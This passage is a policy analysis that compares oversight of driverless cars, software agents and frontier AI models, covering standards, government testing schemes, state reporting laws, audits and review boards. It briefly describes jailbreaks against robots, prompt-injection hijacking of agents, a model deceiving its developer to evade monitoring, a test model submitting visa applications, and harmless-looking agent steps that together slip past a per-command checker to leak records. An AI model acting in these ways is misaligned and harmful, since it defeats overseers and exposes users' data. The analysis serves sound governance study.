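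Other standards cover the engineering, such as ISO 26262 on functional safety, which means avoiding unreasonable risk when a car's electrical or electronic systems malfunction. Engineers rate each hazard for severity (1 to 3), for how often the car is in a situation where the hazard matters (1 to 4) and for controllability (1 to 3). The standard has a table for combining the ratings, but adding them gives the same result. A total of 7 means safety level A, 8 means B, 9 means C and 10 means D, the strictest.

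Controllability here, unlike in TS 8200, means the likelihood that a driver or somebody else nearby can avoid the harm, and a high number means that they probably can't. A fault that could kill (3) in a situation that arises on most journeys (4), but that nearly every driver can handle (1), totals 8 and gets level B. If the car has no driver, engineers would normally rate controllability at 3, which raises the total to 10 and the level to D. The standard's target for dangerous random hardware failures at level D is under one in 100 million hours, ten times stricter than at level B. No AI agent standard yet specifies how much stricter its requirements become when the human is removed.

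A car can also crash when nothing has malfunctioned, for example if a working camera fails to distinguish a white lorry from a bright sky. ISO 21448 covers this kind of weakness, but it leaves malfunctions to ISO 26262 and excludes cybersecurity threats and deliberate actions that clearly violate the intended use (ISO, 2022). These exclusions matter more for machines that run on language models. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which people used "jailbreaks", prompts that get around a model's safeguards, to make robots perform harmful physical tasks. A manufacturer could follow ISO 21448 fully without considering such an attack.

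UL 4600 is the broadest of the vehicle standards. A company using it writes a safety case for a vehicle that operates without human supervision, and an independent assessor reviews the safety case. The standard contains long lists of things engineers tend to forget, and it requires the company to keep checking its assumptions after release. It doesn't set a maximum crash rate.

All of these methods depend on a defined operating environment, which J3016 calls the operational design domain. It may include certain streets, speeds, weather and times of day. Engineers test the car for those conditions, and outside them a Level 4 car must stop somewhere safe. Standards for industrial robots also depend on a known workplace, with fences or limits on speed and force.

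A driverless car can injure someone while carrying out a response meant to be low-risk, such as pulling over. In October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her in front of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits within weeks, and the company recalled 950 cars to change the software.

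Perlo and his colleagues conclude that current robot rules are poorly suited to highly autonomous systems that keep learning, because both features undermine tests designed for a fixed machine in a known setting. They recommend mandatory testing and certification but warn that the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation already overlap confusingly.

### Standards for software agents

Standards for software agents are at an early stage. In January 2026, CAISI asked the public how to secure them. It distinguished between agents hijacked by hostile text, agents built on tampered models, and agents that pursue something their users didn't intend even though nobody has attacked their models. In February it announced an initiative covering industry-led agent standards, open protocols, and research on agent security and identity. NIST asked in a separate concept paper how companies should identify agents,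 limit their permissions and trace their actions to a responsible person.

Hijacking is the best understood of these problems. An agent that reads a web page may follow instructions hidden in it, because the model receives the page and the user's instructions as one stream of text. When CAISI's predecessor tested an agent in January 2025, known attacks succeeded in 11 per cent of attempts, but new attacks that testers designed for that model succeeded in 81 per cent. The model is long out of date, but a good score against known attacks is probably still weak evidence that an agent will resist new ones.

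NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue already formally applies to agents because it counts a process acting on a person's behalf as a user. Its controls limit what each user can access and record what each user does. They work less well when instructions in a stranger's email can redirect an authorised agent, because the agent stays within its permissions and the log shows only valid commands. In October 2026, NIST's project page for its planned agent overlays listed no drafts.

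In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. It advises companies to limit an agent's tools and access before deploying it, name the people responsible for it, test and monitor it, and tell users what it can do. The framework also calls for human approval at significant checkpoints, such as before an irreversible action, and warns that people who approve many requests tend to stop reading them.

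The University of California, Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity published its *Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile* in February 2026. It adapts NIST's AI Risk Management Framework to agents and covers dangers that Singapore's framework treats more lightly, such as deception and groups of agents acting together. Because current tests are unreliable, it recommends treating sufficiently capable agents as untrusted. Given the hijacking results, this more cautious starting point is better than Singapore's, but both documents are only guidance.

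### A coding agent with a day's access

Suppose a software company gives a coding agent 24 hours to move its customer records to a new database. The agent can read and change live data, deploy code and search the web. It issues a command every five seconds, or 17,280 in all.

The weapons rules don't apply because the agent isn't a weapon. Directive 3000.09 also excludes autonomous cyberspace capabilities. If a military unit used the same agent to wreck an enemy's database, a state party to the Protocol would probably have to review it under Article 36, but the American directive would not cover it. An official who heard that the Pentagon "has a policy on autonomous systems" would probably assume that the directive covers such an agent.

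J3016 and ISO 26262 don't apply either, but UL 4600's method would be useful. The company could define an operating environment, such as one database, a list of permitted commands and no payments, and then argue from evidence that the agent is safe within it. Web access would weaken the argument, because anyone can write a page that the agent might read.

| Part of the job | Most useful document | What it leaves open |
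|---|---|---|
| Access to data and code | SP 800-53 | Whether a permitted command is a sensible one |
| Deleting or publishing records | Singapore's framework | How to recognise every irreversible action |
| Stopping the agent | TS 8200 | How quickly, and whether stopping is safe |
| Unintended or deceptive behaviour | Berkeley's profile | What test result is good enough |
| Overall argument for safety | UL 4600, by analogy | What evidence would be convincing |

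Human approval of every command is unrealistic. At 30 seconds per command, an engineer would need 144 hours to check one day's commands. If software passes on only the riskiest 1 per cent, checking takes about an hour and a half, but the engineer then relies on the software to identify the risky commands. If 20 of the day's commands are irreversible and the software catches each independently with a probability of 95 per cent, there is a 64 per cent chance that it misses at least one.

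Stopping the agent raises the problem that Cruise had, because a sudden halt may be worse than letting the agent finish. Halfway through the move, some records are in the old database and some in the new one. TS 8200 includes a concept from database engineering, the atomic operation, which a system performs completely or not at all. The company can group changes to its data this way and undo them, but it can't undo an email to 50,000 customers. An engineer who takes over from the agent also needs to understand the previous 10,000 commands, much as a Level 3 driver who has been watching a film needs to understand the traffic.

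None of the documents deals well with harm that builds up from individually harmless steps. The agent might copy customer records to a test server to check its work, then open that server to an outside contractor who is fixing a bug. The company's rules allow both actions, and a checker who sees one command at a time would approve each, but together they leak the records. The documents also set no limit on how often an agent may cause serious damage, although ISO 26262 sets such a limit for hardware failures.

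### Triggers, checkers and penalties

Different events trigger oversight for each kind of autonomy. A state's decision to study or acquire a weapon triggers Article 36, and plans to develop or field certain weapons trigger the Pentagon's approvals. For cars, the trigger is usually a product launch or a permit application. A company can give a coding agent access to its live systems without triggering any requirement, unless the agent's task falls under another law, such as the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses.

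Article 36 applies to a weapon, means or method of warfare, the directive to a weapon system, and J3016 to a driving feature. Agent guidance applies to a model together with its tools and permissions. Users can change those tools and permissions quickly, which also makes agents harder to measure. Weapons reviewers assess lawfulness and performance in expected conditions, and car engineers have failure rates and a defined environment. Agent testers have success rates on particular tasks and attacks, but these rates may change when someone connects another tool.

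States and the Pentagon check their own weapons. Independent assessors examine a UL 4600 safety case, and transport regulators can investigate crashes themselves. A company that deploys a software agent normally checks its own arrangements, perhaps with help from a customer or insurer.

The penalties follow the same pattern. A state that skips an Article 36 review breaks its treaty obligation, but no inspector checks compliance. A Pentagon programme without approval should stop unless the deputy secretary waives the review. Regulators can take cars off the road, as California did with Cruise's. A company that ignores Singapore's framework or Berkeley's profile faces no penalty, although a customer whose records it leaked could cite either document in a lawsuit.

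## Government and third-party review of frontier models

Most checks on software agents depend on the company that built or deployed the agent. Governments have begun to examine frontier models, and some now press developers to give other outsiders access. These arrangements differ widely in what reviewers may see and do.

### What separates a review from a consultation

A building inspector carries out a review. The homeowner has to call the inspector before covering the wiring, and the inspector can enter the house, compares the work with a published code, has no stake in the sale, and can order the builders to stop. A homeowner who shows the plans to an architect friend is only consulting the friend, who sees what the homeowner chooses to show and has no say in what happens next.

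A full review therefore has a trigger, access to the model, published criteria, independence and the power to act. These features come from applying the coverage questions to a review body instead of a document, and they depend on one another. A reviewer who can stop a release but can't examine the model will either use that power blindly or not use it. A reviewer with full access but no published criteria can't show the developer or anyone else why a model failed.

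### Executive Order 14409

The main federal arrangement for examining models before release is Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Its text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), provides for the following process:

1. The Treasury, the NSA (the US signals intelligence agency) and CISA, working with other agencies, develop a classified benchmark of advanced cyber abilities and choose a threshold on it.
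2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still developing meets the threshold.
3. The NSA's director decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and others. A model that meets the threshold is a "covered frontier model".
4. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
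5. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly so that companies running critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences early.

Developers take part only if they want to. The order also states that the section creates no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that offered three days would still be within the scheme. The order doesn't specify what happens if the testers find something alarming, so a developer could presumably still release the model on schedule. The benchmark covers only cyber ability, so a model that could help an amateur make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not be a covered frontier model.

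The Congressional Research Service says further gaps could appear if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks. It also warns that gathering sensitive model details in federal systems could attract attackers, and that the order relies on existing agency funds.

The agencies had until 1 August to finish. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the voluntary framework was ready but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House had not disclosed the document, the testing metrics or the date companies would start using it. The framework still appears to be unpublished, so outsiders can't tell whether the NSA has designated any model or turned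 one down.

Secrecy also affects developers, who may not know in advance whether a model will meet the threshold, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. The firm adds that the criteria will not go through the public comment process usual for federal standards, and it expects voluntary schemes with many participants to become standards of care. A claimant might then argue that a developer was careless not to take part, while a developer that did take part could not show a jury the classified test. Foreign companies have another reason to hesitate, because they would be giving an unreleased model to an American intelligence agency.

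### One agency as rule-maker and examiner

Mingyan Liu makes the main criticism of this design in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, and nobody outside the agencies can catch a mistake. There are no published criteria for "trusted partners," although that status brings early access to the most capable models and may be worth a lot of money.

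Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint some of its federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centres already have secure buildings and staff with security clearances, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers' fees. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, much as they do under FedRAMP, the approval scheme for government cloud services. NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners.

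This would help, but the centres would be more independent of the developers than of the government. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which would also appoint the assessors. An engineer at such a centre would probably report a faulty test to the agency, but the centre would be less likely to dispute a designation in public.

There is also a reasonable case for secrecy. A good test of hacking ability may include unfixed software flaws, and publishing it would reveal them to attackers. Developers could also train on published questions, deliberately or by accident, and their models' scores would then rise faster than the models' ability. The threshold might also reveal which attacks the NSA finds hard.

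These reasons justify hiding the questions and perhaps the exact threshold, but not how a company becomes a trusted partner, how many models the NSA has assessed, or how long the assessments took. The NSA could do something similar to driving examiners, who publish what a candidate must be able to do but not the test route.

### A demand to suspend a model

The administration has gone beyond voluntary testing at least once. It required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service's July 2026 note on the order. The note does not give a legal basis for the suspension requirement.

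Order 14409 can't have supplied the legal authority for the demand, because its testing scheme is voluntary and the order disclaims any licensing power. A president also can't create such a power by order without support from the Constitution or an act of Congress. The demand must therefore have rested on some other legal authority, such as export control law, or on government pressure that the company preferred not to fight. The difference matters to the next developer because a court can enforce the limits of a statute, whereas a company that gives in to pressure has no rule to cite when it wants the suspension lifted.

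*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a proposed federal licensing system as formalising the administration's current approach. If this is right, the United States already has something close to licensing in practice, but without published criteria or a way to appeal.

### CAISSI and its British counterpart

CAISI, the testing centre inside NIST, has a longer record with frontier models. In 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give NIST access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not include every frontier developer. Companies could also decline to sign, and the centre had no power to delay a release.

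Publishing the results would partly offset that weakness, since customers and journalists can act on bad findings even if the tester can't. But the centre has stopped publishing its research, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press investigation carried by ABC News. In August, Congress began asking why the reports on how safely AI systems performed had suddenly stopped.

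Two former officials also told the Associated Press that CAISSI's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a report of plans to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. The three would answer to the president's science policy director and the National Cyber Director, whom the commerce secretary had already invited to help manage the centre.

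Critics fear that officials could alter or suppress findings the industry dislikes. Others argue that closeness to the president could bring the centre prominence and money. Both could be right, since an office may gain influence over decisions while losing the freedom to publish unwelcome results. For a reviewer, the loss would outweigh the gain unless somebody else published the results.

The centre also has unstable leadership and a small budget. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and dismissed him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and NIST's head is now filling in. The budget is $10 million a year, which ABC News puts at about an eighth of the British counterpart's.

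The British government founded its AI Security Institute in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In late 2024, the institute and the American centre jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI and published their findings. The British institute was also founded without legal powers to demand access to a model or block its release. More funding would improve its tests, but a developer that found them inconvenient could still stop cooperating.

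### The EU AI Office

The European Commission's AI Office has legal powers over general-purpose models that the American and British testers lack. Under the AI Act, the Commission can evaluate a model when the provider's documents don't settle whether the provider complies, or when it wants to investigate systemic risks. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means, and it can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation. It can fine a provider as much for refusing access as for breaching its other duties. If the evaluation finds problems, the Commission can require the provider to reduce the risk, restrict the model, or withdraw it from the market.

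A scientific panel of independent experts can start this process by alerting the AI Office if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, or that a model belongs in the systemic-risk group but has not been placed there. None of the American arrangements gives outside scientists a formal way to start such a process.

Liu's objection to the NSA partly applies to the European Commission, which writes the guidelines and then enforces the rules. But the guidelines are public, and a provider can challenge the Commission's decisions at the EU's Court of Justice.

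| Reviewer | Trigger | Access | Published criteria | Independence | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA under order 14409 | The developer asks | Up to 30 days, by agreement | None | Separate from developers, but applies its own threshold | None under the order |
| CAISSI | An agreement with the developer | By agreement | Draft guidance on some tests | In doubt since the White House became involved | None |
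| UK AI Security Institute | An agreement with the developer | By agreement | Published methods, but no pass mark | Government-funded | None |
| EU AI Office | The Commission's decision, sometimes after an alert | A legal right, backed by fines | The AI Act, guidelines and Code of Practice | Separate from developers, but enforces its own guidelines | Can restrict or withdraw a model |

Of the four arrangements, only the EU's resembles the building inspector's, but it has practical weaknesses. The Act doesn't require approval before release, so an evaluation may start when millions of people already use the model. The Commission's evaluation unit is small, and its powers took effect only in August 2026, so it has had little time to build a record.

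### Reporting to the states

American states have mostly chosen to collect information. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* called its approach "trust but verify", and SB 53 follows it by requiring safety frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports.

In California, developers must report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Large developers must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, normally every three months. In New York, developers will have 72 hours to report incidents to the Department of Financial Services.

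If a developer subject to both laws discovers a qualifying incident on 1 March 2027, it must report it to New York by 4 March and to California by 16 March. When an incident counts under both laws, developers will probably work to New York's deadline.

Many worrying incidents don't qualify as critical safety incidents under California's SB 53. A loss of control over a model, like the theft of its weights, qualifies only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its own developer to get around monitoring can qualify without any injury, but only if this happens outside testing and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. In October 2026, the White House's new AI task force took up its first case, an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications, as Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. A developer would probably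 not have to report a similar incident to California, although regulators could learn from such a near miss.

The task force, officially the Super Intelligence Force, plans a broader reporting system to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Its leaders told companies that "delayed notification" would "not be tolerated". However, its first official meeting did not cover new laws or rules, so it is unclear what consequences a company would face for reporting late. The task force gave itself until 12 February 2027, 120 days from 15 October, to decide how the government should handle the technology.

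### How much California can verify

The "verify" half of California's approach is much less developed than the "trust" half. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so the state has to rely on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's own suspicions. The group campaigns for stricter federal rules, but its description of the law is fair. SB 53 requires developers to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but it doesn't require outside evaluation.

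Legislators also dropped a provision that would have let the attorney general adapt the law by writing rules on its definitions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The final version leaves any changes to the legislature.

The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, whose lead writer is Scott Singer, takes a more favourable view of the law, treating it mainly as a way to produce evidence. Governments may lock in bad rules if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. Making developers disclose what they know lets a state learn before it commits itself. The report still wants California to strengthen its ecosystem of evaluators and make sure the government gets enough information on serious incidents.

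Singer and his co-writers argue that early choices about how to implement the law will shape its effect for years, including how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials sort incident reports by urgency. Suppose the Office of Emergency Services receives 300 reports of users getting around safeguards and one of a model hiding its actions from its developer's monitoring software. The office has long experience with wildfires and earthquakes, but here it would need a rule for deciding which reports to read first and staff who understand the reasons for that order.

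Those staff are scarce, and they move between employers. One of the report's writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, another has gone to Anthropic, and an adviser on the report has gone to OpenAI. A state that wants independent reviewers will often be choosing from people who have worked for a developer or might want to. These moves don't show that anyone's judgement was biased, and regulators benefit from hiring people who know the field.

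### What would an auditor audit against?

Illinois's yearly independent audits will begin in 2028, but developers may have auditors sooner under a White House agreement. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", a four-point plan that includes independent audits (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). President Trump told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

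The plan had no dates until December. The companies have since agreed to hire an external auditor, form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. SpaceX is now listed in place of xAI, which it owns. The companies are to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

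The order of these deadlines is odd because a company can hire its auditor a month before it has its own standards in place, which the auditor would presumably check.

Auditors under the state laws face the same difficulty, because the most obvious document for them to use is the developer's safety framework. Suppose one company promises that outside experts will spend 500 hours attacking its safeguards, and they spend 450. Another promises "appropriate" testing and does 20 hours. An auditor who compares each company with its own document would fail the first and pass the second, which would give the first company a reason to write a vaguer framework the next year.

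Financial auditing avoids this because companies don't write their own accounting rules. In the United States, a separate private board sets them, and since the Enron scandal another board has inspected the auditors of public companies. Companies still choose and pay their auditors, which is a weakness. Frontier AI developers also pay their auditors, but they have no equivalent of either board. California's companion laws on auditors and verification organisations may eventually provide part of the oversight of auditors.

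An auditor could use ISO/IEC 42001 to check how a company is run, or the EU's Code of Practice to check how it manages risk, but neither document sets a score above which a model is too dangerous to release. Without such a score, an auditor can still check, for example, that the tests took place, that the published results match the company's logs, and that the company released the model it tested. These checks would catch a company that lied about its tests, but they wouldn't show whether the tests were too easy.

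Some groups want the government to supply the missing standard. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other organisations wrote to the Senate's leaders asking for mandatory independent audits and for binding safety standards set by the government, not the companies. In December, Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) called for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release. Microsoft, which isn't among the six companies, wants industry expertise to inform the requirements from the start. This is sensible because the industry has most of the expertise, but it also usually leads to requirements that suit the companies.

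### Hazard levels and resident examiners

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), which names no author, is a more ambitious proposal. It would answer the auditor's question with a public scale of AI hazard levels and the safeguards each level requires. NIST, the Energy Department's national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would define the scale, which would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would check it against real incidents and have six months to publish it.

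This approach is modeled on the Energy Department's hazard categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle pathogens. In a laboratory, the precautions depend on the danger of the pathogen, and the finance director does not set them. At biosafety level 2, researchers work with germs that cause moderate disease and follow fairly ordinary precautions. At level 4, they handle viruses such as Ebola in sealed suits or sealed cabinets.

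The proposal's second part would place teams of federal examiners inside the companies that develop the most advanced models. The examiners would have full access to facilities and models and would check safeguards during development. They would cover national security, but not business decisions or content moderation. Similar teams already work at large American banks and nuclear power plants, and the Pentagon stations staff in its contractors' factories. A third part would apply weapons-testing rules to AI in high-risk military and intelligence work. Contractors that knowingly concealed serious risks could face civil liability.

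In principle, this would give a review all five features, but the proposal is less clear about who could stop a release than about who could observe one.

Several bills in Congress are more specific. Hashim and colleagues compare three, each of which would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models:

- **SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft with sponsors from both parties. Government evaluators inside the companies would test models before internal use as well as before release, and models would have to meet government standards.
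- **MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff. A developer would need approval for each release, and independent verification organisations would do the testing.
- **FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan. It also relies on verification organisations but sets no binding federal safety standards, so the auditor's question would stay open.

None of the three would override stronger state laws. An earlier draft from Senate negotiators would have done so, in exchange for a federal duty of care and a power to block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, so if Congress passed it in January 2027, the evaluators would start in July 2028. The commerce secretary's emergency powers to halt a model would take effect almost at once, but until then the secretary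 would have to use them without the evaluators' findings.

### Objections to the nuclear and biological comparison

The Energy Department assigns a nuclear facility's category largely from how much radioactive material it holds and what an accident could release. Inspectors can weigh plutonium, and its effects are well understood, but there is no comparable measure of a model's ability to help with a weapon, and test results change with the prompt and the tools. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It regards arguments as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power as an aspiration, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability. OpenAI isn't neutral on this, since it would have to meet any stricter requirement, but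 developers' tests support its claim.

The objection is weaker against biosafety levels, which have never rested on a single measurement. Experts judge how easily a germ spreads, how ill it makes people and whether a treatment exists, and they sometimes disagree. The levels are still useful because a laboratory that knows its level also knows which doors, filters and training it needs. An AI scale could work in the same rough way if the agencies published their reasons and corrected mistakes quickly.

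A new laboratory computer also doesn't make a germ more dangerous, but a model may become more dangerous if somebody connects it to a code editor or fine-tunes it on new data. Examiners would have to assign a level to the model together with its tools, and reassess it when either changed. A developer that changes its product every week would either need weekly reviews or start describing its changes as minor to avoid them.

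Containment is a more serious problem for the comparison. Laboratories protect the public by keeping Ebola inside, while developers build models to sell to millions of people. The sealed-laboratory approach makes sense for protecting a model's weights and for a dangerous model that a company uses only internally, but a released model needs safeguards that work when the public uses it. An American examiner also has no authority over a foreign developer, and a model can no longer be contained once anyone publishes its weights.

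Cost is a weak objection to assigning government examiners to AI companies. Ten examiners at each of six companies, at $250,000 a year each, would cost $15 million a year. That is 50% more than CAISI's entire budget, but very little compared with what the companies spend on training. It would be harder to find 60 people with the right skills who would accept a government salary.

Examiners who spend years at one company may also come to see things as its staff do. The US nuclear regulator limits this risk by moving its resident inspectors between plants. Banking, the proposal's other model, shows that access and expertise may not be enough. Federal Reserve supervisors had identified serious weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank well before it failed in March 2023 with 31 supervisory findings still open. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that the supervisors had not done enough to make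 the bank fix its problems quickly.

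## Review boards inside universities, laboratories and companies

Universities and hospitals already have boards that can stop a risky project before it begins. An ethics board can refuse an experiment on patients, and a biosafety committee can refuse one on a virus. Having these boards review AI projects too would be quicker than creating a new regulator, but under their current rules they never see most AI work.

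### Research ethics boards

Most American research ethics boards, called institutional review boards, follow the Common Rule. This federal regulation grew out of scandals such as the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. The rule applies to research that a participating federal agency conducts or funds, though many universities apply it more widely.

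The rule applies only if a project meets the definitions of both research and human subject. Research is currently defined as a systematic investigation, including testing and evaluation, that is "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge", according to Michigan State University's *Defining Research with Human Subjects*. UT Tyler's *Key Definitions* defines a human subject as a living individual about whom an investigator either obtains information by intervening or interacting with the person, or obtains, uses, studies, analyses or generates identifiable private information. UT Tyler adds that each board decides for itself what "generalizable" means, so two universities may classify the same project differently.

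A university team that trains a language model on public web pages is probably doing research, but it usually has no human subjects. The team doesn't interact with the people who wrote the pages, and the rule treats information as private only if people could reasonably expect that nobody would observe it or make it public, so a blog post doesn't count. Testing the finished model on virology questions involves no human subjects either. A company that trains a model with its own money is normally outside the rule, whatever data it uses.

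Private companies can experiment on people without such a review. In 2012, Facebook changed the mix of happy and sad posts that about 689,000 users saw, to see whether this changed what those users posted. Facebook ran the experiment itself, and Cornell University's board decided it didn't need to review the work of the Cornell researchers involved, because they had seen only the results.

Some AI studies qualify as human subjects research. If a university recruits volunteers to try laboratory tasks with a chatbot's help, the review board will check that they gave consent and that the laboratory is safe. It won't ask whether anyone should release a chatbot that turns out to help novices a great deal. Under the Common Rule, boards should not consider "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy. This restriction is useful because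 it prevents a board from blocking a study of drug laws just because its members dislike the policies the findings might support, but it also excludes most of what policymakers worry about with AI.

### Stanford's review of risks to society

Much of an ethics board's power comes from its influence over research funding. The Department of Health and Human Services' *Definitions for purposes of this policy* (2020) defines "certification" as an institution's official notice to the supporting agency that a board has approved a project. Stanford University also used funding as leverage in 2020, when it began reviewing the harms to society that ethics boards have to ignore.

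*Ethics and Society Review* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021) describes a review process for researchers applying for certain grants. Applicants add a short statement about the risks their project poses to society, to groups within it and to the world, and explain how they will reduce those risks. A panel of academics from different fields reads the statement and may discuss changes with the applicants. The grant programme releases the money only after they have completed the process.

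Suppose a team wants to predict which hospital patients will miss appointments. An ethics board would mostly ask how the team protects patients' records. Stanford's panel might also ask whether hospitals would use the predictions to double-book poorer patients, and whether the team could design the system to offer them transport instead.

In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals for AI grants and asked 16 of the teams to discuss or revise their plans. The Stanford Daily reports that all 16 said they would do so voluntarily in future, and that 67 per cent said the process had influenced their design. As 67 per cent of 16 is not a whole number, some teams presumably didn't answer that question. Among all the researchers surveyed, 58 per cent said the process had influenced their design, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 37 to 77 per cent.

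The survey results are encouraging for a new review process. They are fair evidence that researchers will tolerate the process and that many change their plans, but they can't show whether the changes prevented any harm, because nobody compared the projects with similar ones that skipped the review. The respondents might also want more grants from the same programme, which could have biased their answers.

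The idea could spread through federal funding. UIDP's *Contemporary Concerns* (2024) explains that the CHIPS and Science Act directs the National Science Foundation to consider ethical, social, safety and security issues when it reviews grant applications. When the foundation asked for advice, scholars at Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, described their experience, including the administrative difficulties of setting up such a process. Even if every federal funder copied Stanford's process, it wouldn't cover a frontier developer that pays for training with its investors' money.

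### Biosafety and dual-use review

Biosafety committees oversee work with physical material. An American institution that receives National Institutes of Health funding for work with recombinant or synthetic genetic material must have one. The committee checks whether the laboratory's equipment, procedures and training suit the danger. It needs at least five members, including two with no other connection to the institution, and since June 2025 institutions have had to publish its minutes. A separate law requires anyone, including private companies, to register with the government if they possess certain pathogens or toxins, such as the Ebola virus.

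Dual-use review covers research that could help people do harm even if the laboratory is safe. For about a decade, US policy combined a list of 15 agents with a list of seven kinds of experiment, such as making an agent resistant to treatment. In May 2024 the White House published a broader policy, due to take effect a year later.

On 5 May 2025, the day before the 2024 federal policy on risky biological research took effect, President Trump signed an order on "dangerous gain-of-function research", which broadly means making an infectious agent or toxin more harmful. The order ended federal funding for this work in countries such as China and suspended it elsewhere until a new policy was ready. Trump also called for a plan to deal with research that has no federal funding. The White House science office had 120 days to replace the 2024 policy but missed the September 2025 deadline. Universities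 had to work from the order, notices from their funders, and the 2024 policy, which they knew would change.

The table shows what the various boards would review at a federally funded university.

| Activity | Ethics board | Biosafety committee | Dual-use review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model on public web pages | Usually no | No | No |
| Volunteers trying laboratory tasks with a chatbot's help | Yes | Only if they handle covered genetic material | Usually no |
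| Designing a more dangerous virus on a computer | No | No | Encouraged by the 2024 policy, but not required |
| Making that virus | No | Yes | Yes |

A virus that exists only on a computer may therefore trigger no review until somebody orders the genetic material or starts laboratory work. This is partly reasonable, because a file can't infect anyone and many designs would fail in practice. But if the designer has already published the design, a committee that first learns of it at the laboratory stage can't recall it. People who intend harm won't submit their plans to a committee, which is one reason to examine the AI models that could help them.

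### Anthropic's judgement of its own model

Developers do that examination themselves. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 explains the company's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower threshold, CB-1, concerns help for non-experts with known weapons. A model reaches the higher threshold, CB-2, if it could do the job of the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

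In November 2026, Anthropic judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the CB-2 threshold. Mythos 5.2 is the same model as Claude Fable 5.2, which anyone can use, but with looser safeguards. Organisations working on biomedical research or cybersecurity have to apply for it, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

Some of the evidence suggested that the model was more dangerous. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages from Anthropic's account, in which 32 participants worked with the model's help on one of two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other about rare earths. Twenty-seven said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Claude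 Opus 5.5.

However, no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic also found that the model often misjudged which technical details mattered and overestimated how new its ideas were.

Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, agrees that the model probably fell short of CB-2. But he wants Anthropic to say what score would have crossed the threshold, and he doubts that its method would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. Comparisons with earlier models add to that problem, because a series of modest differences can add up to a large one. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, one reason for the same verdict was that the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1.

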